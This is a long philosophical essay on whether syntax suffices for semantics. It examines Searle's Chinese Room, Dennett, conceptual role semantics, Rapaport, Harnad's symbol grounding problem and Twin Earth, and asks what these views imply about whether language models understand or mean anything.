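Programmers can be misled by the names they choose to remind themselves what each part of a program is for. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". In his main example, quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question. McDermott says the researcher should call it "G0034" instead and see whether he can convince himself or anyone else that G0034 implements some part of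 understanding. The computer runs the program the same way under either name, so a good argument that the program understands should still hold after the change.

*Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Paine, 2009), a summary of McDermott's paper, reports that he also devoted three pages to the label "is a". For example, a program might store a link labelled "is a" between "Nana" and "cat", with a rule that copies to "Nana" everything stored about "cat". The program will correctly conclude that Nana has fur, but if it also stores that cats are found on six continents, it will conclude that Nana is found on six continents. A person who reads "is a" knows which conclusions to draw, but the program has only the copying rule.

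Renaming the parts of a program removes a bad reason to think the program understands, but it doesn't show that the program fails to understand. A neuroscientist could replace every name on a map of a patient's brain with a code, and the patient would still understand English.

In 1977 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, observed in *Artificial Intelligence Systems That Understand* that the field had borrowed the words "thinking", "comprehending" and, increasingly, "understanding" from psychology. He added that AI researchers probably used these terms more freely than experimental psychologists, who had inherited a suspicion of them from behaviourism.

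Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of tests. When machines outscored people on benchmarks with names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation", newspapers reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Mitchell replied that the benchmarks tested only narrow versions of these abilities, and that machines could exploit statistical shortcuts in the questions. Language models have improved greatly since 2021, but a high score alone still doesn't show that a model has the ability the test is named after.

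Others try to avoid the problem by coining new terms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes Yildirim and Paul's proposal to credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that make useful predictions possible. Critics objected that even this term was too generous because, in their view, the models "don't know anything" in the human sense.

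### Meaning for programmers and search engines

Computer scientists use "semantics" in a technical sense that involves no understanding. The rules that turned `(* (+ 4 3) (- 9 7))` into `14` depend only on the form of the marks, and yet computer scientists call a set of rules like these an operational semantics. They usually state the rules as transitions between configurations. A configuration consists of the instructions that remain and the current contents of memory. Here is a run of the program `x := x + 1; y := x`, where `:=` means "store the value on the right under the name on the left":

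| Instructions remaining | Memory |
|---|---|
| `x := x + 1; y := x` | x = 3, y = 0 |
| `y := x` | x = 4, y = 0 |
| none | x = 4, y = 4 |

On this approach, the meaning of an instruction is the change it makes to the configuration. This lets programmers prove that two programs are equivalent. For example, `x := x + 1; y := x` and `y := x + 1; x := y` are different texts, but they leave the memory in the same final state whatever x and y were at the start. Programmers can properly say that the two differ in syntax but have the same semantics, in the sense that they produce the same final result. But this kind of meaning doesn't determine whether x counts hamburgers or missiles.

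If "semantics" means the effects of instructions, programs obviously have it, and Searle never denied this. Dennett uses the word in this sense when he argues that the "internal semantics of the machine language" makes a program more than a pattern of marks, but in the previous paragraph he uses it for intentionality. Boden's claim that instructions have a minimal kind of meaning depends on the same shift between senses.

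Engineers who work with text use "semantic" in yet another way. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, a newsletter essay, explains it with a graph that places animals by how deadly and how fast they are. The rattlesnake, at (8, 3), is closer to the scorpion, at (5, 2), than to the tiger, at (10, 10). Language models place words in a similar space with thousands of dimensions, where words that are close together tend to be similar in meaning. "Banana" is closer to "apple" than to "bandana", although "banana" and "bandana" differ by only one letter. The essay concludes that the models have semantics in some sense, and that Searle's argument therefore fails against them.

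Semantic search relies on the same kind of space. The search engine turns the query and each page into a row of numbers and returns the pages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Someone who types "cheap flights" can find a page about "low-cost air travel", though the phrases share no words. "Semantic" is a reasonable name here because it distinguishes this method from matching words by spelling.

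The graph of animals makes the case look stronger than it is because its axes have English labels. If we relabel them "sweetness" and "price", every distance stays the same, so the distances can't determine that the graph is about danger and speed. The labels work like the markers in Markerese. The person who drew the graph also already knew about tigers, whereas a language model gets its numbers from text, and training doesn't label the dimensions. The numbers may still have meaning, but calling the space "semantic" establishes only that it groups words people use in similar ways.

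### Dennett's charge against Searle

Dennett accuses Searle of confusing the claim that we cannot derive semantics from syntax with the claim that we cannot derive "the consciousness of semantics" from syntax. He thinks that Searle's real subject is introspective consciousness, what it is like to understand Chinese, and that the talk of semantics is a distraction.

Dennett's main evidence is Searle's concession that a robot could get around in the world as well as a person and still have no mind. If so, whatever the robot lacks makes no difference that an observer could detect. Dennett asks how Searle knows that all human brains have it. Perhaps left-handed people's brains only imitate the brains that produce genuine intentionality, and asking left-handers would not help, since they would answer as everyone else does. Dennett also points out that the thought experiment depends on the first-person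 view of the man in the room.

The charge is justified against the thought experiment. Our reason for accepting that the man doesn't understand Chinese is that he would be aware of it if he did. That is good evidence about him but, as Cole argued, not about any other mind the program might produce. The charge has less force against the three-premise argument, which doesn't mention awareness, unless the thought experiment is the only support for the premise about syntax.

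It is less clear whether Searle intended to link understanding to consciousness from the start. *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* points out that his 1980 paper doesn't mention consciousness, while in 2010 he described himself as having shown that running a program is not sufficient "for consciousness or intentionality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original argument does not directly support this shift, and people who reject the link could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness, or that a robot might be as conscious as a dog but understand no language.

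Dennett complained in 1987 that Searle did not so much as consider unconscious meaning. Three years later, Searle gave an argument about exactly that. Its conclusion, which he named the Connection Principle, is that an unconscious mental state can be about something only if it is accessible to consciousness in principle. The argument has six steps, but its core is this:

1. A mental state represents its object under some aspect. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta under the aspect "Jocasta" and not under the aspect "my Mum".
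2. Facts that an outside observer could establish, about neurons or behaviour, do not fully determine the aspect.
3. While a belief is unconscious, as when Oedipus is asleep, nothing is there except the state of his neurons.
4. The sleeping Oedipus can therefore have a belief with a particular aspect only because that state could produce a conscious thought that has it.

Searle aimed this at cognitive scientists who explain our abilities by mental processes that nobody could ever become conscious of. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel distinguishes two claims in what Searle wrote. The first is that only something capable of having conscious intentional states can have intentional states at all. The second is that each unconscious intentional state must itself be potentially conscious. Someone might accept the first and reject the second, for instance by allowing that a conscious speaker also has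 rules of grammar in her head that she could never bring to mind.

The claim about beings is the important one for machines. If it is true, a machine that could never be conscious could never mean anything, however good its program. That would give Searle a reason to think that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, but only if syntax is also not sufficient for consciousness, which is disputed. Chalmers, who thinks that the right organisation is enough for conscious experience, could accept the link between meaning and consciousness and still hold that some programs have minds. And if the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics depends on the Connection Principle, it can't be true by definition, though Searle sometimes said it was.

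The second step of the argument seems the most doubtful. Oedipus's behaviour does distinguish the aspects, and Fodor explained the difference by the forms of two representations, which need not be conscious. Searle can answer that behaviour is only evidence of an aspect and does not constitute it, but then he has to explain how consciousness does. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that his argument amounts to saying that potential consciousness is the only thing he can think of that would separate original intentionality from fake intentionality. González Castán (1999), in *The Connection Principle and the classificatory scheme of reality*, argues that Searle's theory gives no coherent picture of unconscious mental states.

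Dennett rejects the search for that difference. He holds that a running program of the right kind, on a fast enough machine, has derived intentionality. He also holds that "there is no such thing as intrinsic intentionality", so people have only the derived kind too. He and Searle appear to disagree about whether syntax suffices for semantics, but they also disagree about what semantics would be.

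### Copying hieroglyphs

In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, Krzanowski (2025) uses a thought experiment to describe the opposite case, consciousness without understanding. Someone copies Egyptian hieroglyphs. The copier is conscious and draws each sign on purpose, and an Egyptologist can read the result, but the copier does not know what the signs mean.

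Krzanowski concludes that consciousness is not enough for meaning, even in an agent that also has goals. He distinguishes having goals from having states that can be correct or incorrect for the system itself, as a belief can be. He argues that even if language models turned out to be conscious, it would not follow that they mean anything by their words. He does not claim to refute theories on which meaning depends on how a system is organised.

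Someone can consciously copy hieroglyphs without understanding them, but the Chinese Room already included a similar case, since the man in the room is conscious and understands no Chinese. The copier doesn't count against Searle's link between consciousness and meaning, because Searle holds that consciousness is necessary for meaning, and the example shows only that it isn't sufficient for understanding a given set of signs. Meaning without consciousness, the possibility Dennett raises, would refute Searle, but the copier isn't an example of it.

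The conclusion about machines also does not follow from the case. The copier has many meaningful thoughts, such as the thought that the next sign is a bird, which would be false if the sign were a snake. The case therefore shows that a conscious agent can fail to understand particular symbols, but not that one could have no meaningful states at all. Like the copier, a conscious language model might have meaningful states that its printed words do not express.

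### Searle's premise, sense by sense

If syntax is grammar and semantics is reference, Searle's premise is plainly true. English grammar treats "cat" and "dog" alike. If everyone swapped the two words, the grammar would stay the same, but each word would refer to the other animal.

The premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics also holds if syntax means rules for manipulating symbols by their shape, and we have only those rules to work out what the symbols refer to. Putnam's permutation argument shows that such rules do not determine what the symbols refer to.

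If "semantics" means what a program does, Searle's premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics is false, because the rules for moving from one configuration to the next are the semantics. Defining meaning as conceptual role makes the premise false nearly as easily. If the meaning of "dog" is its pattern of connections with other symbols, a system with the right pattern has the meaning. The dispute is then about whether meaning really is conceptual role. William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, goes further and redefines semantics as a relation among symbols.

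The word "sufficient" is also ambiguous when applied to the statistics of text. The statistics might be sufficient for working out what words refer to without being what gives the words their reference, just as footprints may be enough for a detective to work out who was in the garden without being what made him be there. So the claim that a model could learn meanings from text is compatible with the claim that text could not give the model's own words a meaning.

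Searle's premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics is most disputed when syntax means rules for manipulating symbols by their shape and semantics means understanding. His argument against strong AI needs both of these meanings. People who call the premise obvious are often thinking of syntax as grammar. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who agrees with much of Searle's argument, denied it was ever obvious that a running syntactic system could not generate semantics. In *Harnad responds*, he remarks that Searle can't imagine how a gymful of boys could think, and that he, Harnad, can't imagine how a lump of neurons could.

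The answer also depends on what understanding is. *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* proposes to define it as processing information in broadly the way human brains do when people have the experience of understanding. On that definition, whether a program understands is a question for research on brains and programs. If understanding must include the experience, the essay says we may never know whether a program understands. In that case, Searle's premise would be a claim about consciousness, and examples about grammar or reference would not support it.

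### Three recent claims about language models

In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and Alex Hanna describe language models as systems that "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent". The claim that models only manipulate form is false if "form" means grammar, because models reliably complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", though "Lyon" would be just as grammatical. It is true if manipulating form means applying rules to symbols according to their shapes, since a model is a program that does arithmetic on codes for tokens. But the same would be true of a program that simulated a Chinese speaker's brain, so showing that models lack understanding requires a separate argument. Freire and colleagues observe that the related description of models as "stochastic parrots" works as an argument only if meaning consists in reference and the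 intentions of speakers.

The psychologist Gary Lupyan quotes Bender and Hanna to disagree with them. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) holds that "What counts is use!" He compares models with his five-year-old, who speaks well but can't explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical. He also describes an informal experiment in which people and GPT-5 had to write grammatical sentences that were as meaningless as possible, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". Participants rated the two sets as about equally meaningless. GPT-5 can evidently separate grammar from sense on request, which models that have only learned to predict text struggle to do. This is evidence of understanding if understanding is a skill in using words, but not evidence about whether the model's word "velvet" refers to velvet or whether the model intends to communicate anything.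 Lupyan and his opponents could therefore both be right, since they are discussing different things.

A second claim comes from Freire and colleagues, who report strong evidence that a model's internal states encode information about the "semantic structure" of its input. In "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul is loved by Jerry", the grammatical subjects differ but the lover is the same. A state that marked Jerry as the lover in both would track more than the grammatical subject. It is natural to call such a state semantic, but this doesn't show that it refers to a man called Jerry. Freire and colleagues add that a model may not use the information a researcher can extract from its states.

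Krzanowski's third claim concerns "statistical semantics", a name for patterns in which words occur together. He argues that it is dubious to suggest that meaning emerges from training a language model, since semantics plays no part in the process. Training only compares predicted tokens with actual ones, but reference and truth still affect the statistics, because people often write "white" after "snow is" because snow is white. That alone would not make the model's words refer to snow, just as tree rings depend on past rainfall without being statements about it. But meaning must be able to emerge from processes that lack it, since people mean things even though no single neuron's activity involves reference.

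Krzanowski also imagines a model trained entirely on grammatical nonsense and points out that it would still be fluent, which is a good reason not to infer meaning from fluency. But if asked for the capital of France, that model would be no more likely to answer Paris than any other city. A model trained on ordinary text gets it right, so it must have learned something from the text besides fluency.

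## Whether meaning can come from relations among symbols

If a word's meaning is its conceptual role, its pattern of connections with other symbols, then Searle's premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics is false. Several philosophers have defended such theories, which are convincing for some words, but most of these philosophers include more than symbols in their accounts of meaning.

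### The meaning of "and"

*Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block 1997) defines conceptual role semantics as the view that a representation's meaning is its role in the thinker's cognitive life, including perception, thought and decision-making. It is a metasemantic theory. The role includes what a thought would cause in other circumstances as well as what it actually causes. Gilbert Harman is one of the view's main defenders, and *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* traces the view back to Rudolf Carnap in the 1930s and Wilfrid Sellars in the 1950s.

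Logical words are the best case for the theory. Suppose that someone joins sentences with an unfamiliar symbol, `#`, and reasons with it as follows:

- If she accepts P and accepts Q, she accepts `P # Q`.
- If she accepts `P # Q`, she accepts P.
- If she accepts `P # Q`, she accepts Q.

It seems clear that `#` means "and". It can't mean "or", because "Rex is a dog or Rex is a cat" does not imply that Rex is a cat. If her rules preserve truth, they fix when `P # Q` is true. The first rule makes it true whenever P and Q are both true. The other two make it false whenever either is false, since otherwise a rule would lead from a truth to a falsehood. These cases are exhaustive, and together they give the clause for "and" in Tarski's definition of truth. Rules for handling a symbol can therefore be enough to settle its meaning. The permutation argument doesn't conflict with this, because it changes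 what names and predicates refer to but not what "and" means.

Block argues that scientific terms work in a similar way. Students of Newtonian mechanics learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by solving problems with them, because the terms can be defined only through one another. Fodor once argued that learning a word requires learning its definition, that very few words have definitions in simpler terms, and that we must therefore be born with most of our concepts, including the concept of a zipper. We can avoid this odd conclusion if we learn words by learning to use them.

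### Perception, action and Twin Earth

Scientific terms, unlike "and", can relate to one another in the same way but mean different things. Newton's law F = ma (force equals mass times acceleration) has the same form as Ohm's law V = IR (voltage equals current times resistance). Someone who knew only how the letters in each equation relate to one another could not tell which was about motion and which about electricity. Physicists can tell, partly because they know how to weigh things and read a voltmeter.

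In Block's theory, conceptual roles include the effects of perception on thought and of thought on action. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, Block (1986) compares "I am in danger of being run over" with "Ned Block is in danger of being run over". When he says them, they are true in the same circumstances. But only believing the first is sure to make him jump, because he might have forgotten that he is Ned Block. Block takes this difference in how the two beliefs produce action to be a difference in one aspect of their meaning.

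Putnam's Twin Earth case seems to show that roles inside the head are not enough to determine meaning. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a different substance that resembles H<sub>2</sub>O in every ordinary way. A woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth draw the same inferences with the word "water", but she refers to H<sub>2</sub>O and her double refers to XYZ.

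Block describes two ways for the theory to accommodate this. On a two-factor theory, one part of meaning is a role that stops at the sense organs and muscles, and the other is reference, which has to be explained by something else, such as causes. Harman prefers a single factor, with "long-arm" roles that extend into the world, so that the role of "water" includes its connection with the stuff in rivers. Either way, relations among symbols supply only part of the meaning of "water". Even the internal roles connect symbols with sense organs and muscles, so a theory that uses only symbols needs a different account of perception, such as Rapaport's.

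### Rapaport's syntactic semantics

In *How to Pass a Turing Test*, Rapaport (2000) rejects Searle's premise outright and maintains that syntax is sufficient for semantics. He starts from Morris's definitions, on which syntax concerns the relations of signs to one another and semantics concerns their relations to other things. His argument goes as follows:

1. Take a set of symbols and a set containing their meanings. The relations between the two sets are semantic.
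2. Combine them into one larger set. Each relation that ran from a symbol to its meaning now runs from one member of the larger set to another.
3. Relations among the members of a single set are syntactic, so the semantic relations have become syntactic ones.

Putting the cat Nana and the name "Nana" into one set is only a formal step. It doesn't put the cat in anyone's head, so Rapaport needs to show that the meanings are already inside the system. He describes how a child learns the word "tree" when someone points to a tree and says the word. Light from the tree causes one pattern of nerve cells to fire, and the sound causes another. The child's brain associates these two patterns, not the tree and the sound themselves. A computer could make the same kind of association. Cassie, a program that Rapaport's group built, creates nodes in a network for what people tell it and for pictures they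 show it, and can link the two kinds of nodes.

This leaves the question of how the child understands the inner picture of the tree. Rapaport answers that we understand one domain in terms of another that we already understand, and that this chain has to end somewhere. It ends in a domain that we understand in terms of itself, through the relations among its members. He calls this syntactic understanding.

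*Computers Are Syntax All the Way Down* (Rapaport, 2018) gives an example of how much can be inferred from relations among symbols. Researchers gave a program passages from Thomas Malory's *Le Morte Darthur* containing the unfamiliar word "brachet". In one sentence, a white brachet bites a deer. The program also had background information, such as that only hounds bay and only small things can be picked up and carried. It inferred that a brachet is a small, white, valuable hound that can bite, bay and hunt. The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines a brachet as a kind of hound that hunts by scent.

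The result is impressive for so few sentences, even though the program included the colour of one dog in the meaning of "brachet". But it shows only how a new word can get its meaning from words that already have one. The program's "hound" and "white" were themselves symbols connected with other symbols, so whether "brachet" means anything to the program depends on whether they do.

### Helen Keller at the pump

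Rapaport believes that Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing through an illness at nineteen months, escaped from something like a Chinese Room. In *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room*, Rapaport (2007) follows her progress from March 1887, when she met her teacher, Anne Sullivan, at age six.

Sullivan gave Keller objects and spelled their names into her hand with finger movements. Keller soon spelled the words back, in what she later called "monkey-like imitation". By 1 April she could spell 25 nouns and four verbs, but two days later Sullivan wrote that Keller had no idea what the spelling meant. Keller also mixed up "mug" and "milk", or, as she remembered it, "mug" and "water".

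On 5 April Sullivan took Keller to the pump, held one of her hands under the running water and spelled "w-a-t-e-r" into the other. Keller wrote that she then knew that the word meant "the wonderful cool something that was flowing over my hand". In a letter from the time, Sullivan reported that Keller learned thirty new words within a few hours.

Before the pump, Keller already associated spellings with things, and once started to spell "cake" and then led Sullivan towards the cake downstairs. Rapaport suggests that at the pump she learned the concept of a name. He models the change in the network that Cassie uses. Before the pump, an unnamed kind of link connects the node for water with the word "water", so Cassie can use the word but can't have a belief about the link. Afterwards the network also contains a node for the concept of a name, and Cassie can store the belief that water's name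 is "water".

This is a plausible and precise account of what Keller learned, but it doesn't refute Searle, who never denied that brains like Keller's can produce understanding. Her case would count against him only if her nerve cells produced understanding purely by their formal relations, and he and Rapaport disagree about whether they did. Rapaport calls her neuron firings syntactic because they are related to one another within a single system. In that sense the firings in Searle's brain are syntactic too, including the ones that occur when he reads about hamburgers in English.

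### Ford's objection

Jason Michael Ford's *Helen Keller Was Never in a Chinese Room* (2010), a reply to Rapaport, objects among other things that Searle and Rapaport use "syntax" and "semantics" differently. Searle's claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics could be true even if Rapaport is right that syntax in a much wider sense is sufficient for semantics in another sense. Ford also pointed out that Keller could associate the finger-spelling with water she could feel, whereas the man in the room gets no chance to associate the Chinese symbols with anything they stand for.

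In *Yes, She Was!*, Rapaport (2010) answers that his definitions are more general than Searle's but include them. For example, we can explain why "lawyer" and "attorney" are synonyms by saying that both mean the same kind of person, or by observing that each can replace the other in ordinary sentences. The second explanation doesn't mention meanings, so he counts it as syntactic. He grants that there may also be relations between words and things outside the mind, as Searle supposes, but holds that people and computers are "in the same boat" because neither has access to them. If people understand language anyway, the internal relations must be enough for the kind of understanding they have.

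The weak point in this reply is the word "access". The causal chain that connects the name "Nana" with the cat might determine what a speaker's word refers to even if she can't inspect it, just as she can see without knowing anything about her optic nerve. Rapaport accepts that such connections exist, but considers them irrelevant to how a system understands. On Twin Earth, he says, Keller's double would have had the same experience at the pump and would have meant the same by "water". His theory therefore explains the aspect of meaning that the two girls share. If Searle's premise concerns reference, the theory doesn't refute it.

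Rapaport also concedes a good deal to Ford's point about the missing water. He says that the man in the room should receive visual and other sensory input, in a form he can process, as well as Chinese writing. He does not claim that someone could understand everything about hamburgers just by reading about them. Searle would reply that the sensory input is only more symbols, which is fair if the issue is whether running a program guarantees understanding. But the disagreement is then no longer about the original room, where the only input was text.

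### Conceptual roles in language models

Piantadosi and Hill applied conceptual roles to language models in 2022. According to Millière and Buckner, the pair argued that reference can't be essential to meaning, because words like "justice" and phrases like "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful but have no clear referents in the world. Such expressions get their meanings from their places in a web of related concepts. People use those concepts when they write, so text is rich evidence about how the concepts are related. A model could therefore learn the roles from text, without direct contact with the world.

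The argument requires that a whole language could be meaningful without referents, but the examples show only that individual words can be. Perpetual motion machines don't exist, but machines and motion do, and someone who understands those words can work out what a perpetual motion machine would be. The phrase may therefore depend on reference indirectly. "Justice" is harder to explain this way, though people usually learn it partly from particular cases, such as one child getting a bigger slice of cake than another.

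The other half of the argument concerns whether a model has the roles or only learns about them. A historian may know how eighteenth-century chemists reasoned about phlogiston, the substance they thought was released in burning, without reasoning that way herself. Similarly, a model might predict that people who write "Rex is a dog" will go on to treat Rex as an animal, without itself inferring anything. Millière and Buckner call this the most critical problem, and ask whether the statistics a model learns amount to inferences or merely simulate them. One sign of an inference would be that the model's internal state for "dog" helps to produce its state for "animal", which then affects its other answers. Researchers can look for this by experimenting on the networks.

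Block required conceptual roles to run from sensory input to behaviour, and language models have neither in any straightforward sense. This requirement is a much bigger problem for models trained only on text than for people. Models that take in pictures or control robots come closer to meeting it, though having a camera doesn't show that a model's words are connected to the camera's input in the right way.

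Despite his theory, Rapaport does not claim that language models understand. In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (2025), he uses "semantics" only for relations between a system and the world outside it, counts conceptual roles as syntax, and concludes that the models operate syntactically. He adds that human brains, at bottom, just fire neurons, and that almost everyone agrees this produces meaning.

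### If everything connects with everything

There is no obvious limit to which connections belong to a word's conceptual role. One person connects "dog" with "animal", "barks" and "the thing that bit my sister", while another has never heard of the sister. According to holism, the view that every connection contributes to meaning, they mean different things by "dog". Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, argue that holism has unacceptable consequences. *Descriptive Atomism and Foundational Holism* explains the worry that two people who disagree about a sentence would give it different roles and so mean different things by it, which would make genuine disagreement impossible. Nor could a person change her mind without changing what she means.

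Defenders can answer that only some connections matter. The rules for "and" given above are a natural choice, but the essential connections for "dog" are less clear. The traditional candidates are inferences valid by meaning alone, such as from "bachelor" to "unmarried". Quine gave influential reasons to doubt that we can separate these from inferences that rest on facts about the world. Block replies that the essential connections could instead be those that explain the rest of a person's use of the word.

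He also suggests that communication may require only similar meanings, which seems the better answer. Two people with slightly different conceptions of dogs can warn each other about one, and Rapaport (2003), in *What Did You Mean by That?*, adds that speakers who misunderstand each other can negotiate. But we then need a way to tell that one person's "dog" corresponds to another's "dog" and not to her "wolf". If each person has only a web of symbols, we have to match the webs as wholes.

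Fodor and Lepore have a related objection about how meanings combine. Someone may infer "this is dangerous" from "this is a rattling snake" without inferring it from either "this is rattling" or "this is a snake". The role of the phrase then seems not to depend on the roles of its parts, which makes it hard to see how people understand new sentences. Block answers that a theorist can either leave this inference out of the meaning or count the way "rattling" and "snake" behave together as part of each word's role. The second option makes the role of the phrase depend on the roles of its parts, but only trivially, because those roles already include the role of the phrase.

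Holism is no more of a problem for language models than for people. The word "dog" may have a somewhat different role in a model than in any person, but its role also differs from one person to another. If similar roles are enough for two people to share a meaning, a difference in detail is not enough to stop a model from sharing it.

### Truth and mistakes

A further objection is that a sentence's role is different from its truth condition. "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, but its role connects it only with other sentences. Block reports Fodor's complaint that theories explaining meaning by searches through stored symbols might as well take "Napoleon won at Waterloo" to mean directions for finding those words in a library book. Following those directions would lead to more words rather than to Napoleon.

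On a two-factor theory, reference connects the word with Napoleon, and the word's role explains the rest. Fodor and Lepore ask what holds the two factors together. If they are separate, could a sentence have the role of "water is greenish" but be true if and only if 3 is a prime number? Block replies that everyone who accepts that sentences have both roles and truth conditions faces this question, whether or not they call both of them meaning. This is a reasonable defence of the two-factor theory, but it doesn't support the view that relations among symbols are enough for meaning, because the theory also relies on reference.

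Mistakes raise a difficulty that applies to people as much as to machines. Block describes a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke about two people who both answer "5" when asked for 57 + 65. One means addition by "+" and has made an error, since the answer is 122. The other means a function that matches addition except that it gives 5 for these two numbers, so his answer is correct. They give the same answer here, and they may be disposed to give the same answers in other cases too. We therefore can't tell from the role a symbol actually has which uses of it are mistakes. Considering how people would correct themselves doesn't solve the problem, because a correction is just another use of the symbol. Causal theories face a version of the same problem, because a coyote can cause someone to say "dog".

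### Newman's objection

A defender of symbols might say that a system's symbols are about the world because the pattern of relations among them matches the pattern among things. The British mathematician Max Newman objected to a similar idea in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. Newman replied that this would tell us almost nothing except how many things there are, and Russell conceded the point.

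Consider a system with three symbols, `a`, `b` and `c`, and a relation symbol `R`. It accepts `Rab`, `Rbc` and `Rac`, and rejects every other combination. The programmer had the Sun, the Earth and the Moon in mind, but the same pattern fits the contents of a drawer:

| Symbol | In the sky | In the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| `a` | the Sun | a spoon |
| `b` | the Earth | a candle |
| `c` | the Moon | a key |
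| `R` | is larger than | pairs the spoon with the candle, the candle with the key, and the spoon with the key |

The relation in the drawer has no name and is of no interest to anyone, but in mathematics any list of pairs is a relation. Every collection of three things therefore has a relation with this structure. Adding more symbols doesn't help, since a pattern that connects 100,000 objects fits any other collection of 100,000 things. The permutation argument showed that we can reassign the symbols among their usual objects. Newman's argument shows that, if only the pattern matters, the symbols don't have to refer to those objects at all.

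A defender of conceptual roles can reply that a role consists of causal relations among a system's states, not just a pattern. Accepting one sentence, for example, leads the system to accept another, whereas nothing in the drawer causes anything else there. This reply resembles Chalmers's answer to the claim that a wall runs WordStar. It shows that a system can have one definite conceptual role rather than every role at once, but not that the role makes `a` refer to the Sun.

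Something must first restrict what `R` can mean. Lewis's appeal to natural properties would rule out the arbitrary list of pairs, but not relations such as "is heavier than", which is about as natural as "is larger than" and may have the same pattern. If we could establish that `R` means "is larger than", that would greatly narrow what the other symbols could mean, since only one of the six ways of assigning the three symbols to the Sun, the Earth and the Moon would fit. But any other three things of different sizes would fit as well, so we would still need a connection between at least one symbol and a particular object.

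Newman's objection was originally about human knowledge, but it also applies to human meaning if people have nothing but structure to go on. Rapaport, who thinks the brain is a closed system of this kind, writes that if his view implies "some kind of Quinean holism or indeterminacy," then "so be it". Anyone who thinks our words refer more definitely than that must explain what people have besides structure. The natural answer is that people can see that one thing is larger than another, and can point to the Sun. A model trained only on text can do neither, so if its words are connected to things in this way, the connection must come through the people who wrote the text.

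## Whether meaning needs causal contact with the world

If symbols need a link to particular things outside the system, the obvious candidate is a causal link. Horses, for example, cause people to see them and say "horse". Several theories hold that such links give symbols their meaning. The theories differ on which links count, and all have trouble explaining how a symbol can misrepresent something.

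### The dictionary and the zebra

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks how the symbols in a formal system could have meanings of their own, without borrowing them from the people who interpret them. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. Someone who already speaks another language might still succeed, with difficulty, since code-breakers have deciphered ancient scripts by using what they know about languages and the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, and that a system which only manipulates symbols is in that position. In his view, adding everything ever written in Chinese would not help.

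Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Harnad's problem differs from Searle's. Searle asked whether a computer could understand, while Harnad asked only how symbols inside a system could be about anything, and Harnad thought he had the outline of a solution.

Harnad's solution starts from our ability to tell horses apart and judge how alike they are, and our ability to recognise a horse as a horse. He supposes that we compare horses using internal copies of the shapes they cast on the retina. These copies don't explain recognition, because there are endlessly many of them and those of horses blend into those of mules. Recognition requires a detector for the features that reliably separate horses from anything we might confuse with them. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn those features from examples, with feedback on its mistakes,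 and so connect the name "horse" with horses.

A system that has names for horses and for stripes can learn a further name from a description:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

On Harnad's theory, someone who can recognise horses and stripes could learn the meaning of "zebra" from those two words and recognise a zebra at first sight. A Chinese dictionary entry for "zebra" contains the same information, but it helps only readers who can already recognise horses and stripes. "Unicorn" could get its meaning from "horse" and "horn" in the same way, although there are no unicorns to cause anyone to use the word. So the theory requires only that chains of definitions end in words with sensory links, not that speakers have contact with everything their words describe. Harnad doesn't insist that "horse" is one of the words with sensory links.

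Coelho Mollo and Millière object that Harnad's theory connects a name with another representation, such as a stored image or a feature detector, without explaining what makes that representation about horses. Harnad anticipates this objection and answers that the connection with horses is purely causal, though he also says that the stored images mean horses no more than the image in a camera does. But a horse detector has causal connections with many things, including horses, the light they reflect, the shapes on the retina and occasionally a mule seen in fog. We still need to know which of these the name refers to.

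To separate sensory links from reference, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. Engineers then train a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Its internal states would richly connect the word "horse" with the sight and sound of horses, but the network would have learned only from recordings of other people's encounters with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this network differs in degree from a language model, which learns only from other people's text, because both the recordings and the text carry information about the world.

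### Identical heads on Twin Earth

Putnam's Twin Earth story shows why even perfect sensory detectors might not determine what a word refers to. The liquid called "water" on Twin Earth is XYZ, which looks and tastes exactly like H<sub>2</sub>O, so a woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth have the same images and detectors. Putnam set the story in 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry, so neither woman had any belief that could distinguish the liquids. He still held that the woman on Earth would be mistaken if she called a glass of XYZ "water", because her word refers to whatever the liquid around her is.

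We can tell the same story about two identical robots, one on each planet, that run the same program. They go through the same formal steps, but if their symbols for the liquid refer to anything, one robot's symbol refers to H<sub>2</sub>O and the other's to XYZ. The program therefore doesn't determine reference. This supports Searle's premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, if the premise is about reference, but by a route he rejected. If the story is right, what goes on inside a brain doesn't determine reference either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle resisted this turn toward the external world and continued to think of meaning as subjective.

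Putnam argued in 1981 that a brain in a vat, cut off from the world and wired to a computer that feeds it a virtual one, could not wonder whether it was a brain in a vat. It might think in something that sounded like English, but its words "brain" and "vat" would have no connection with brains or vats.

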